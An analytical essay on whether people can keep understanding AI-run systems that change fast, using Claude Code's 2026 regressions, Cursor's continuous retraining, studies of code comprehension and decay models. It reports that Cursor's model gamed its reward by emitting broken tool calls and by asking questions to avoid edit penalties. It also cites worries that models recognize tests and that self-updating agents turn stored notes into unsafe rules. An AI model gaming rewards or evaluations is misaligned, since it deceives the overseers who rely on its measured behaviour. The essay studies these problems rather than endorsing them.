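# Regaining human understanding of AI-run systems that keep changing

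## What it means to lose and regain understanding of a changing system

Companies and public bodies are handing more of their software, online services and office procedures to artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI-run system is a working system whose decisions or code come largely from such models. The people responsible for it need to know it well enough to repair or redirect it. They can lose that knowledge when experienced staff leave, when models take over work that taught people how the system behaved, or when the system itself changes. Regaining it is hard partly because developers retrain and rebuild these systems while other people are still studying an earlier version, so a correct finding can describe a version that no longer runs. One response is to stop changing the system, or change it more slowly, until people catch up. Whether that is necessary or only convenient depends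 on what understanding is and what is changing.

Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant, which consists of an AI model and the software that gives it instructions, files and tools. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits had made the program look frozen. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and staff began to investigate. On March 26, during the investigation, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16 Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, along with an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words, which hurt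 the quality of the code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reversed the reasoning setting on April 7, fixed the bug on April 10 and withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The lower reasoning setting and the memory bug were both live for twelve days. They affected different users on different schedules, and together they looked like a vague general decline, which staff at first could not distinguish from ordinary complaints. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. InfoQ (2026) attributes part of the delay to employees using different builds from the public. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first to editing first.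 She could show that the behavior had changed, but only people with Anthropic's access could trace the change to particular releases. By the time they finished, the product users had complained about in March had a new model and a different default setting.

### Understanding enough for a task

A group of people understands a system like this when they can predict what it will do, explain why, and change it with the intended effect. They can have some of these abilities without the others. After weeks of testing, Anthropic's staff predicted that the word limit would do no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. They found the cause by removing lines from the instructions and measuring what happened. That let them fix the problem by deleting the line, but it didn't explain how a limit on words makes a model write worse code.

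For some purposes, a thin explanation is not enough. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, told Scientific American that a scientist is not satisfied with a program that separates cats from dogs and wants to be able to state the difference. A fuller explanation is also useful in practice because it applies to cases nobody has tested. A team that knows only that deleting a line raised a score has little basis for predicting whether the same change will help the next model.

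Complete understanding is the wrong standard, though, because no one has ever completely understood a large system such as a power grid or a tax authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the coffee supply. Farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas keep it going, most of them out of self-interest, and none of them needs to know the whole. People can understand small systems more fully. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled on Masters of Scale that in his student days researchers "kind of understood everything about what we were doing". He was referring to Bayesian networks, diagrams of probabilities in which every node and link has a clear meaning.

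The workable standard is understanding sufficient for a stated task, and some tasks require more understanding than others. Suppose a tax office uses AI models to choose which returns to audit. If the system picks the wrong people because it misreads one field on a form, correcting the fault means finding where the misreading happens. Changing the system's goal from catching many small errors to catching a few large frauds requires much more understanding. Someone has to know whether the current preference comes from a written instruction, the past cases that shaped the model, or the habits of the officials who act on its output, and what else will change along with it. The office might therefore be able to correct the misreading but not know how to change the goal.

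Loss of understanding is always relative to a group and a task. Regaining understanding means that a group of people can again do the task on the version now running. They need not be the same people who could do it before, and their knowledge may have little in common with their predecessors'.

### The layers that can change

An AI-run system is built on at least one model, which is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights are set by training, in which a program runs the model on examples, measures how far the output falls short of what the developers wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The program repeats this a vast number of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, so nobody can look up what a given one is for. The model's internal activity consists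 of the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. This activity differs with every input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

Researchers can record all of this activity. Crovella, a researcher at Boston University, told SpaceDaily that it is as if every neuron in the model had an instrument attached, which no one can do with a human brain. In the same article, Eric Ho, head of the interpretability company Goodfire, worried about releasing extremely intelligent models "with no understanding of how they work". Both remarks can be true because people still have to find out what the recorded numbers represent.

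Above the weights lie several layers that developers can alter without any training:

- Prompts and tools: the standing instructions that a model receives with each request, and the programs it can call on, such as a search engine or a payment system.
- Memory: whatever the system stores from earlier work and feeds back to the model later.
- Code: the ordinary software around the model, a growing part of which AI models now write.
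- Connections: which models, databases and outside services pass information to one another, and in what order.

Anthropic's problems were all in these upper layers. The company found that its programming interface, which other developers use to reach the same models, was unaffected. A researcher who had studied only the weights of Opus 4.6 would therefore have had no warning that Claude Code was about to get worse. The memory bug also shows why checking layers one at a time is not enough. It arose from the interaction between the session software, the programming interface and the model's extended reasoning, and it passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of testing.

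A system's users are also part of it, and a developer cannot restore them from a backup. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on the social network X in the summer of 2023, with 4,965 users in the main sample. They randomly assigned each user to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 11.7% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people already used to it had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to users continuing to follow the accounts the algorithm led them to. People had chosen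 their own starting feed, so unmeasured differences between the groups may account for part of the asymmetry. If the researchers' explanation is right, turning the algorithm off does not bring back the earlier system, because its users have changed.

By the time the paper on the same experiment appeared online on February 18, 2026, X had released the code of a new feed. PPC Land reported that in this feed, whose code came out on January 20, predictions from a model based on xAI's Grok replaced the earlier hand-made rules. Elon Musk said that updated code would follow every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are specific to one platform and one period, and that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers noticing. Their more general finding, that people keep following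 the accounts an algorithm led them to, may well still hold after the old feed is gone.

### Why the loss might be permanent

People's knowledge of a changing system usually lags somewhat behind it. The more serious worry is that the lag could grow so large that nobody can close it.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about human influence. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, they say, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people for labor, taxes and cooperation, so they cannot neglect them for long. If AI takes over the labor and the thinking, that dependence ends. Deliberate steering weakens too, since people without earnings or bargaining power have fewer means of steering. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insists on strict human oversight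 loses ground to one that does not, and governments feel the same pressure from rival governments. Using one institution to rescue another can also backfire. A state that hands out the wealth AI produces, and no longer lives on its citizens' taxes, has less reason to listen to them.

People lose understanding of a system as AI takes it over, in some areas early on. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, so fewer people may be able to check the work even before machines can do it well. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for citizens to follow without help. Officials who want to review an automated decision may need more AI to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think recovery could eventually become impossible.

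They do not prove that it would. Much of their support for the middle steps is analogy, for instance with states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. They list the location of any tipping points as a question for research, and they hold that intervention is still possible. Their subject is also influence, which is different from understanding. A minister can cancel a program she does not understand, while a critic who understands it well may have no power to change it. Poor understanding makes influence harder to use, but showing that people had lost their influence would not settle whether they could work out how the system operates.

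*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to machines does not by itself amount to permanent loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanence needs its own evidence. The same standard applies to understanding. Its loss would be permanent only if every way of regaining it failed: studying the current version, studying a saved one, replacing the system with something simpler, and training new people to do any of these.

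In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that the window in which people can still come to understand AI is narrowing, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They give several reasons. AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can move too fast for people to understand, so people see the results but not the process behind them. AI agents talk to one another, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. Agents that work with people over long periods learn a great deal about them, including their fears, while people know less and less about the agents. Models may also come to recognize tests and give the answers that evaluators expect. Apart from these technical problems, Horvitz and West worry that people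 may lose interest in understanding and guiding AI.

These are good reasons to expect understanding to become harder, but they don't show when it would become impossible or that it would stay impossible. Horvitz and West don't ask for knowledge of every parameter. They hold that partial understanding is useful, above all when it catches a risk before it is too deeply embedded to undo, and they want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine. The editorial leaves room for hope that AI can stay comprehensible, as *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report on it, also noted. Methods of study are improving too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that he expects researchers to find the key to fully deciphering AI within two years, SpaceDaily reported. Amodei is an interested party, but his prediction and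 the warning are both forecasts, and the outcome depends on whether the systems or the methods for studying them advance faster.

### Three remedies and three meanings of "precondition"

If change is the obstacle, people can freeze the system, version it, or slow its changes. Freezing means stopping changes to the live system for a period, whether or not it keeps running. Versioning means keeping labeled, unchanging copies of past versions, which people can run and study while the live system keeps changing. Slowing means making changes to the live system smaller or less frequent.

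In the Claude Code case, a freeze would have meant no new releases from early March until staff had explained the complaints. This would have kept the memory bug from reaching users during the investigation, but it would also have held back any improvements. With versioning, staff could have run the same tasks on the March 3 build and on each later one. That comparison works only if each saved copy includes the settings, instructions and stored memory as well as the weights, and even a complete copy can't preserve the users as they were. Afterwards, Anthropic mostly chose to slow down changes. It promised waiting periods and gradual release for any change that might trade intelligence for something else, and a broad set of tests for every change to the standing instructions.

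People who call one of these remedies a precondition for understanding may be making any of three claims, which need quite different evidence.

The strongest claim is that the remedy is logically necessary, so that without it no method and no number of people could make understanding possible. A single counterexample disproves a claim like that. Anthropic found and repaired its faults while it kept releasing new versions, including a new model, so a freeze is not logically necessary for correcting every fault. The claim is more plausible for versioning, since an experimenter who compares two conditions needs something to stay the same between them. But that may be a pattern that recurs from version to version, which doesn't require a stored copy.

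A more modest claim is that the remedy is necessary in practice because, with today's methods, staff and pace of updates, people will not reach a usable understanding of a system before it has changed too much for that understanding to apply. Counterexamples from slower systems do not refute this claim. It can be settled only by measuring how long study takes, how often updates arrive, and how much of what people have learned still holds after an update. The maker of the programming tool Cursor has retrained a model on a five-hour cycle, and no team studies a model thoroughly in five hours. Yet if each version barely differs from the one before, last month's findings may still apply. Proposals for an agreed slowdown among developers depend on this claim, or something close to it, because a slowdown is hard to justify if people would reach understanding without one.

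The weakest claim is that the remedy helps, by making understanding easier, quicker or more reliable. This is often plausible and sometimes easy to test, and much of the evidence offered for stronger claims supports only this one. For example, in Rudolphina's *Moraliser, plagiarism engine, miracle machine*, researchers at the University of Vienna say that people should take the time to really understand AI instead of making it ever bigger and faster. That is a reason to expect slowing down to help. A reader who already fears that the chance to understand AI is disappearing may easily take it to mean that only slowing down will work. Supporting that stronger claim would take evidence that people had tried to keep up with a system changing at full speed, with good methods and enough staff, and had failed.

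## How fast the systems change and how fast people can study them

Whether people can keep up with an AI-run system depends on how often it changes and how long they take to understand it. Developers have published fairly exact figures for how often their systems change. There are fewer measurements of how long people take to understand a system, and most come from small experiments with programmers or from investigations whose start and end dates are public.

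### A new model every five hours

Cursor's programming tool runs on Composer, a model that reads a customer's files, edits them and runs commands. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains Composer on its customers' reactions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers usually do this with simulated tasks. Simulating a computer is fairly easy but simulating the person in front of it is not, so Cursor uses real customers. The cycle has five steps:

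1. Customers work with the current checkpoint, which is the saved weights of the model at one moment in its training. Software in their editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turn the responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how each weight should move to earn more reward, and moves it.
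4. Cursor runs the new weights through a set of tests to see whether anything has become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, and customers start producing data for the next one.

All this takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints in a week. The speed matters because training works best when the data come from the same model that the program is adjusting, and a slower cycle would mean using data from an earlier version. In trials with Composer 1.5, customers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles these gains took, so the change from one checkpoint to the next could be very small.

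Training of this kind also strengthens behavior that earns reward in ways the developers never wanted. Cursor's staff found two cases while the loop was running. In one, the training program originally threw away any example in which Composer malformed a tool call, such as a call to read a file, which it often has to make. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken call brought no penalty and a proper attempt risked one. Staff fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

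The other, subtler exploit was to ask the customer a clarifying question instead of making an edit. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so asking a question let it avoid the penalty for a bad one. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward countered the shift away from editing. The share of responses with an edit would have kept dropping steeply if staff hadn't noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

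In both cases people explained a fault and corrected it without stopping the system, because the cause lay in the reward rules, which stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next. An engineer who understood the rule about malformed calls knew something about every checkpoint trained under it. However, Jackson and colleagues do not report how long either exploit went unnoticed, and the number of exploits that staff missed cannot be known from a list of those they caught. The researchers argue that real users make cheating harder, because cheating that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people with work to do. That seems less true of clarifying questions, which a user may take for diligence. Staff caught that exploit because they were already tracking how often Composer made edits.

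Cursor also makes larger replacements alongside the five-hour cycle. Composer 2 came out in March, the same month as the post about Composer 1.5, and Composer 2.5 followed, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If it builds them, people will have more models to understand at once as well as over time, and a finding about one organization's version may not hold for another's.

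### Eight times the code, or 45 times

The code around the models is growing quickly too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged (added) eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

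Anthropic gave a far larger number for the third quarter of 2026. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it said that the code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 average and that Claude wrote over 90% of September's contributions, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

The two figures may not measure the same thing. If they do, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, after taking over a year to grow eightfold, which is possible. Both are daily amounts per engineer with 2024 as the baseline (although *When AI builds itself* elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025). But the figure of eight is for lines merged by a typical engineer, while the figure of 45 is for average contributions, and a few people running many agents could pull up that average. Anthropic warns that such counts differ.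 Its 80% covers merged production code, while the 90% its executives had quoted earlier includes scripts and experiments.

A rough calculation adds to the doubt. If Claude wrote 80% of the output when the total was eight times the 2024 level, the rest was about 1.6 times that level. If it wrote 90% when the total was 45 times the 2024 level, the rest was about 4.5 times that level. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing several times as much as they did in 2024, so the remainder probably includes a good deal of machine-generated material that Anthropic does not credit to Claude. Output clearly rose severalfold by the middle of 2026 and appears to have kept rising, but the step from eight to 45 is a poor guide to how much faster it rose over the summer.

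Even the smaller multiple is more than people can keep up with by reading. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". A reviewing program based on Claude now reads every proposed change, and the company calculates that the program would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. This makes checking faster, but people may learn nothing from a bug that one program writes and another removes. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

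AI can also shorten the time people need to find things out, at least when a quick test shows whether an answer is right. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to find the cause. Claude tried one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

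Other organizations besides Anthropic have more code than people can read. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations who build AI agents for programming, and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that colleagues had started to give up on reading them. Another described a growing backlog of unreviewed work. Teams often knowingly accepted code they did not understand because it worked and a deadline was near.

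### Change without a release

The same interviewees described systems that changed although nobody on the team had touched them. Their agents rely on a model that another company runs. When that company updates the model, the agent may plan its work or use its tools differently, even though its code and instructions haven't changed. Workarounds that a team built for the old model's weaknesses may then be useless or limit what the new model can do.

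Some agents change themselves. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, use the term self-evolving for an agent whose own experience updates something that it will reuse later. They describe the agent at step *t* as

*A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ),

where Θ stands for the model's weights, *M* for its memory, *T* for its tools and skills, and *W* for its workflows, the rules that decide which step or which agent comes next. The agent attempts a task and receives feedback. An update mechanism uses the record of the attempt to propose changes to any of the four parts, selects one or none, and applies it. The result is *A*ₜ₊₁, which takes on the next task. An agent can go through this after every job, and no release note marks the occasion.

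Suppose an office agent pays invoices, and a manager once approves an unusual payment by telephone. The agent stores a note of this and later condenses several such notes into a procedure under which a telephone call is enough to approve any payment. The original note was true and harmless, but applying it more widely made it dangerous. Chen and colleagues treat this as a central problem of such systems, because legitimate information can acquire more authority than it had at its source. An auditor who examined only the model would miss the change, since the weights are the same as before. Two initially identical copies of the agent may also have different procedures within weeks because they handled different invoices.

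It is difficult to verify that a repair to such a system has worked. A bad rule can remain stored but unused for a long time, then influence the agent again when it is retrieved, so a month of normal behavior does not show that the rule is gone. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether repairs last once the agent starts adapting again.

### How long people take to understand code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well programmers understand code shortly after producing it. The researchers recruited students, academic staff and professional developers, and analyzed the results of 35 of them. The three small Java exercises were removing a line break from the end of a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat program,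 and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and did not tell participants that a test of understanding would follow.

The experimenter then planted errors in the code, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. Each program the participant had written received four errors, and a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about contained five. Participants had to find the errors without outside help.

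| Code | Errors found | Time spent searching | Time per error, adjusted for task, order and participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code is modest and barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants needed about 15 minutes to program a task with AI and about 25 without it. The search for errors that followed took half a minute longer with AI-assisted code, and they missed more errors. Memory explains some of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in self-written code, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. Those who used most of the AI's output unchanged and pasted in the task description instead of writing their own requests did worst.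 More than half rated their understanding of the two programs equally.

The row for unseen code may be the most relevant to AI-run systems, because agents now write whole programs that nobody assembled piece by piece. Each exercise consisted of one method, a short named block of instructions. As an illustration, a person who spent about four minutes on each method could inspect about 115 in an eight-hour day, but would overlook a third of the errors and know nothing about how the methods work together. The errors were artificial, the researchers used whichever volunteers were available, and the AI was a chat program running a fairly small model. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could make matters worse, by leaving people less to correct, or better, by writing code closer to what they expect. They also cite an experiment in which students who built a website with a coding agent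 could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

Knowing one piece of code is of limited use when the next version replaces it. People who must study version after version also need general skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) examined whether AI help gets in the way of acquiring it. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

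The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster. Their scores depended heavily on how they used it, and Shen and Tamkin distinguish six styles of use. In three of them, people left most of the thinking to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations or worked through the concepts themselves, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The highest-scoring group let the AI generate code and then made sure they understood it. They took about 24 minutes, hardly longer than the AI group as a whole.

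The groups were small, and participants chose their own style, so more curious programmers may have picked the better styles. A quiz on the same day also doesn't measure what people will remember in a month. If the effect carries over to ordinary work, the teams that delegate most will have more unfamiliar code to study than other teams, and less practice studying it.

### Cognitive debt

Researchers call this growing shortfall cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has of its software and the understanding its current or future work requires. The name follows technical debt, a programmers' term for the extra work that hasty, messy code causes later. By this definition, a team has no cognitive debt for code it will never need to change or explain, and a gap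 in one person's knowledge does not add to the team's debt if a colleague can fill it.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a course in which student teams built software products at speed. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She distinguishes this loss of shared understanding from what she calls intent debt, the absence of any record of a system's goals and the reasons behind it. People can work out how code behaves by studying it for long enough, but the code does not show which alternatives developers rejected or why, and Storey warns that such reasons can be impossible to recover later.

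The debt is hard to see while the software works, so the signs are indirect. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practicing developers. Some suggest watching whether repairs after a failure take longer than they used to. Another recommends a quarterly audit of the files that change most often, to check which of them AI wrote and whether two engineers can explain each one.

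Most of the methods these sources describe for regaining understanding are older than generative AI, and nearly all of them take up people's time. Two developers retype a complicated algorithm together and discuss it as they go. Teams rotate responsibility for components, hold regular sessions on changes made mostly by AI, or track down the engineers who used to maintain a system. Several sources recommend restructuring the code by hand, because nobody can improve what they do not understand. Storey suggests a newer method. Because code now takes little effort to produce, a team can have an agent build a feature again with a different design and use the exercise to rebuild its understanding of the feature. Some developers ask AI to explain the code or quiz them about it. One source cautions that such explanations are a starting point, and that the team still has to decide what it believes.

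How fast these practices work is unknown. The sources are accounts by people who chose to write about the problem. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately do not count how many sources recommend each practice, and they call for trials in real workplaces. In Lyu and colleagues' survey of agent builders, only 54% considered it effective to hand the maintenance of poorly understood code back to AI, the lowest rating of the twelve practices in the survey. That practice keeps the software running but does not improve people's understanding of it.

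### From event to explanation

A single Java method is weak evidence about systems in which many programs interact, where even a short event can take months to explain. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 147 days later, on September 30.

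The report traces the fall to a mutual fund company's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and then traded them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's automatic safeguards halted trading for five seconds.

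The investigators had advantages that people studying AI-run systems often lack. The trading programs followed rules that people had written, and detailed records of the trades existed. The event was also over, so no later update could change what they were trying to explain. The market kept changing while they worked, however. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic trading pauses for individual stocks. The explanation was also incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

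A claim about a system that is still changing can go out of date before anyone finishes checking it. Suppose a company states that its current models are unlikely to do serious harm. Outside reviewers spend three months checking this and agree, mainly because the models are not capable enough. By then the company may have released a more capable model, which the reviewers' conclusion does not cover.

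Calendar delays like the regulators' overstate how hard the questions were, because they include drafting, approvals and waiting for data. But systems can change a lot in that time. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release about 700 checkpoints in 147 days. The delay also varies widely with the question. Claude found the faulty debugging flag in two hours, while Anthropic's staff needed more than a week for the memory bug in Claude Code.

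### Whether lines and releases measure the right thing

The number of releases or lines of code does not measure how much of what people know has stopped being true, so these numbers do not show that people can no longer keep up. They would show that if each release made one explanation obsolete.

The number of lines of code added can overstate or understate how much a system has changed. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At one organization in the study by Lyu and colleagues, AI-written code rose from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. The employee who reported this could not say what the additional lines were worth, and thought the number useful only as a warning. Some of the growth in such counts is padding. Another interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places, along with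 a function that nothing called. Padding takes readers time, because they have to discover that it does nothing, but it doesn't change the system's behavior. A very small addition sometimes does. The one-line word limit in Claude Code measurably lowered the quality of its work. An outside company's model update can alter an agent without adding any lines.

Counts of saved changes have the same weakness, because each change counts as one whether it corrects a spelling mistake or replaces the model that makes the decisions. Programmers recorded about one billion changes in 2025 on GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's software, and by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week.

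Counting releases is no better a way to measure how fast these systems change, because releases differ so much in size. Cursor reported gains of a few percent for Composer 1.5, so most of its checkpoints probably behaved much like the ones before them, yet each counts as one release, just as the switch to Composer 2 does. A small average change can also hide a large change in one behavior, as when Composer began to ask questions instead of making edits. A count of releases also misses the changes in agents that rewrite their own memory.

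A more useful measure would track how much of what people had understood about a system still holds after an update. A team could write down what it expects one version to do in a set of situations, keep the predictions that prove correct, and test them again on the next version. The share that still hold is the survival rate of the team's findings. Some predictions would need more weight, since a wrong one about who may approve a payment matters more than several wrong ones about the wording of an email. By this measure, a million duplicated lines might be almost no change, while the office agent's new rule about telephone calls might be a large one.

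## When a moving system can still be understood

Whether a survival rate of 99% per update is good enough depends on how many updates arrive while people are studying the system. A small illustrative model gives the exact relationship. Its only real number is the interval of five hours between updates, the fastest pace that Jackson and colleagues report for Cursor.

### How quickly findings expire

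Suppose a study takes *T* days, an update arrives every *t* days, and a share *s* of findings survives each update. During the study *T*/*t* updates arrive. If each of them spares the same share of whatever is left, the share of findings about the original version that still hold at the end is

*s*^(*T*/*t*).

If a system is updated every five hours, a 30-day study spans 144 updates. If 99% of findings remain true after each update, only about 24% still hold when the study ends. If 99.9% remain true after each update, about 87% still hold. Half the findings become outdated within about two weeks in the first case, and within nearly five months in the second.

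A team could hardly tell from a single update which case it is in. If it retested 100 findings after five hours, it would expect to lose one in the first case and probably none in the second. If it retested them after a month, it would expect 24 to hold in the first case and 87 in the second. Old findings are therefore much better than new ones for estimating *s*.

The 24% figure applies to a team that spends the whole month studying the version that was live on the first day. If a team always studied the current version and made findings at a steady pace, about 53% of its findings would still hold on day 30, because they would be more recent on average. However, the team could not run any experiment that needs the same version for more than five hours.

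### Study that never stops

Most teams keep studying a system for as long as they are responsible for it. Let *K* be the share of what a team needs to know for its task that it currently knows correctly. Study adds to *K* and updates subtract from it:

change in *K* per day = *a*(1 − *K*) − *d* × *K*.

The study rate *a* is the fraction of the missing knowledge that the team acquires each day. The decay rate *d* is the fraction of its existing knowledge that updates make false each day, and it follows from the survival rate: *d* = (−ln *s*)/*t*. Over time the gains and losses come into balance, and *K* settles at

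*K* = *a*/(*a* + *d*).

For a team with *a* = 1/60 per day, *K* would rise from 0 to 39% in one month and 63% in two if the system were frozen. If the system is updated every five hours and 99% of findings survive each update, *d* is about 0.048 per day and *K* settles near 26%, and further months of the same work do not raise it. If 99.9% survive, *K* settles near 78%.

Only the ratio of *a* to *d* matters here, so either studying twice as fast or halving the amount of change would raise *K* from 26% to 41%. To keep *K* at 80%, a team must study at four times the decay rate. This team would have to work almost twelve times as fast as it does now, or the updates would have to leave at least 99.91% of its findings intact.

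If neither is possible and the task requires 80%, the team needs a freeze on changes. Starting from 26%, it would reach 80% after about 79 days. Once updates resumed at the old pace, its knowledge would drop to 33% within another month. A freeze suits a task that people can finish before updates resume, such as a redesign, but does little for ongoing work such as daily supervision.

### Fewer and larger releases

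A company could also release the same total amount of change less often. In the model, each monthly release then combines the changes from 144 small updates and leaves 24% of what the team knows still correct.

| Time between releases | *K* just after a release | Average *K* | *K* just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 30 days | 11% | 30% | 46% |
| 90 days | 1% | 49% | 78% |
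| 180 days | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Monthly releases raise the average only from 26% to about 30%. The team reaches a peak near 46%, but just before a release that undoes most of it. Halving the total change while keeping the five-hour interval would raise the average more.

Much longer intervals between releases do help, because once a release has invalidated everything a team knows, adding more changes to it does no further harm to their understanding. Half-yearly releases are in effect a series of long freezes, but the team knows almost nothing about the system just after each release, when new faults are likely to appear. Releasing less often therefore helps little unless the company also makes fewer changes overall or leaves gaps longer than people need to study a version.

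### What learning theory proves

Computer scientists have studied a more general version of this problem since the early 1990s. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) ask how long someone can nap before losing touch with the world. Their Rip van Winkle wakes up at intervals. Each time, he must say whether a randomly chosen action is appropriate in the current state of the world, and someone tells him the right answer before he goes back to sleep. If the world could change arbitrarily while he slept, he could do no better than guess. Helmbold and Long therefore limit the drift by assuming that, between one waking and the next, the right answer changes for at most a share Δ of the questions he might face.

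Their method keeps a certain number of the most recent examples, ignores everything older, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. With too few examples, a wrong rule may fit by luck. With too many, some of the examples are out of date. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the trade-off in a simple form. Leaving out constant factors, the error is at most about

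√(ν/*r*) + *r*Δ,

where *r* is the number of recent examples and ν measures how flexible the available rules are. (Formally, ν is the largest number of cases to which the rules can give every possible combination of yes and no answers.) The first term shrinks as *r* grows and the second increases. At the best choice of *r*, the error is proportional to the cube root of νΔ. As long as the drift stays slow, the error stays small indefinitely, and the world never has to stop.

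For example, suppose ν is 10 and the right answer changes for one question in a million between one example and the next. With the constants set to one, the learner does best by keeping about 13,600 examples, and its error rate is about 4%. If the answers change a thousand times faster, the learner should keep only about 136 examples, and its error rate rises to about 41%, little better than tossing a coin.

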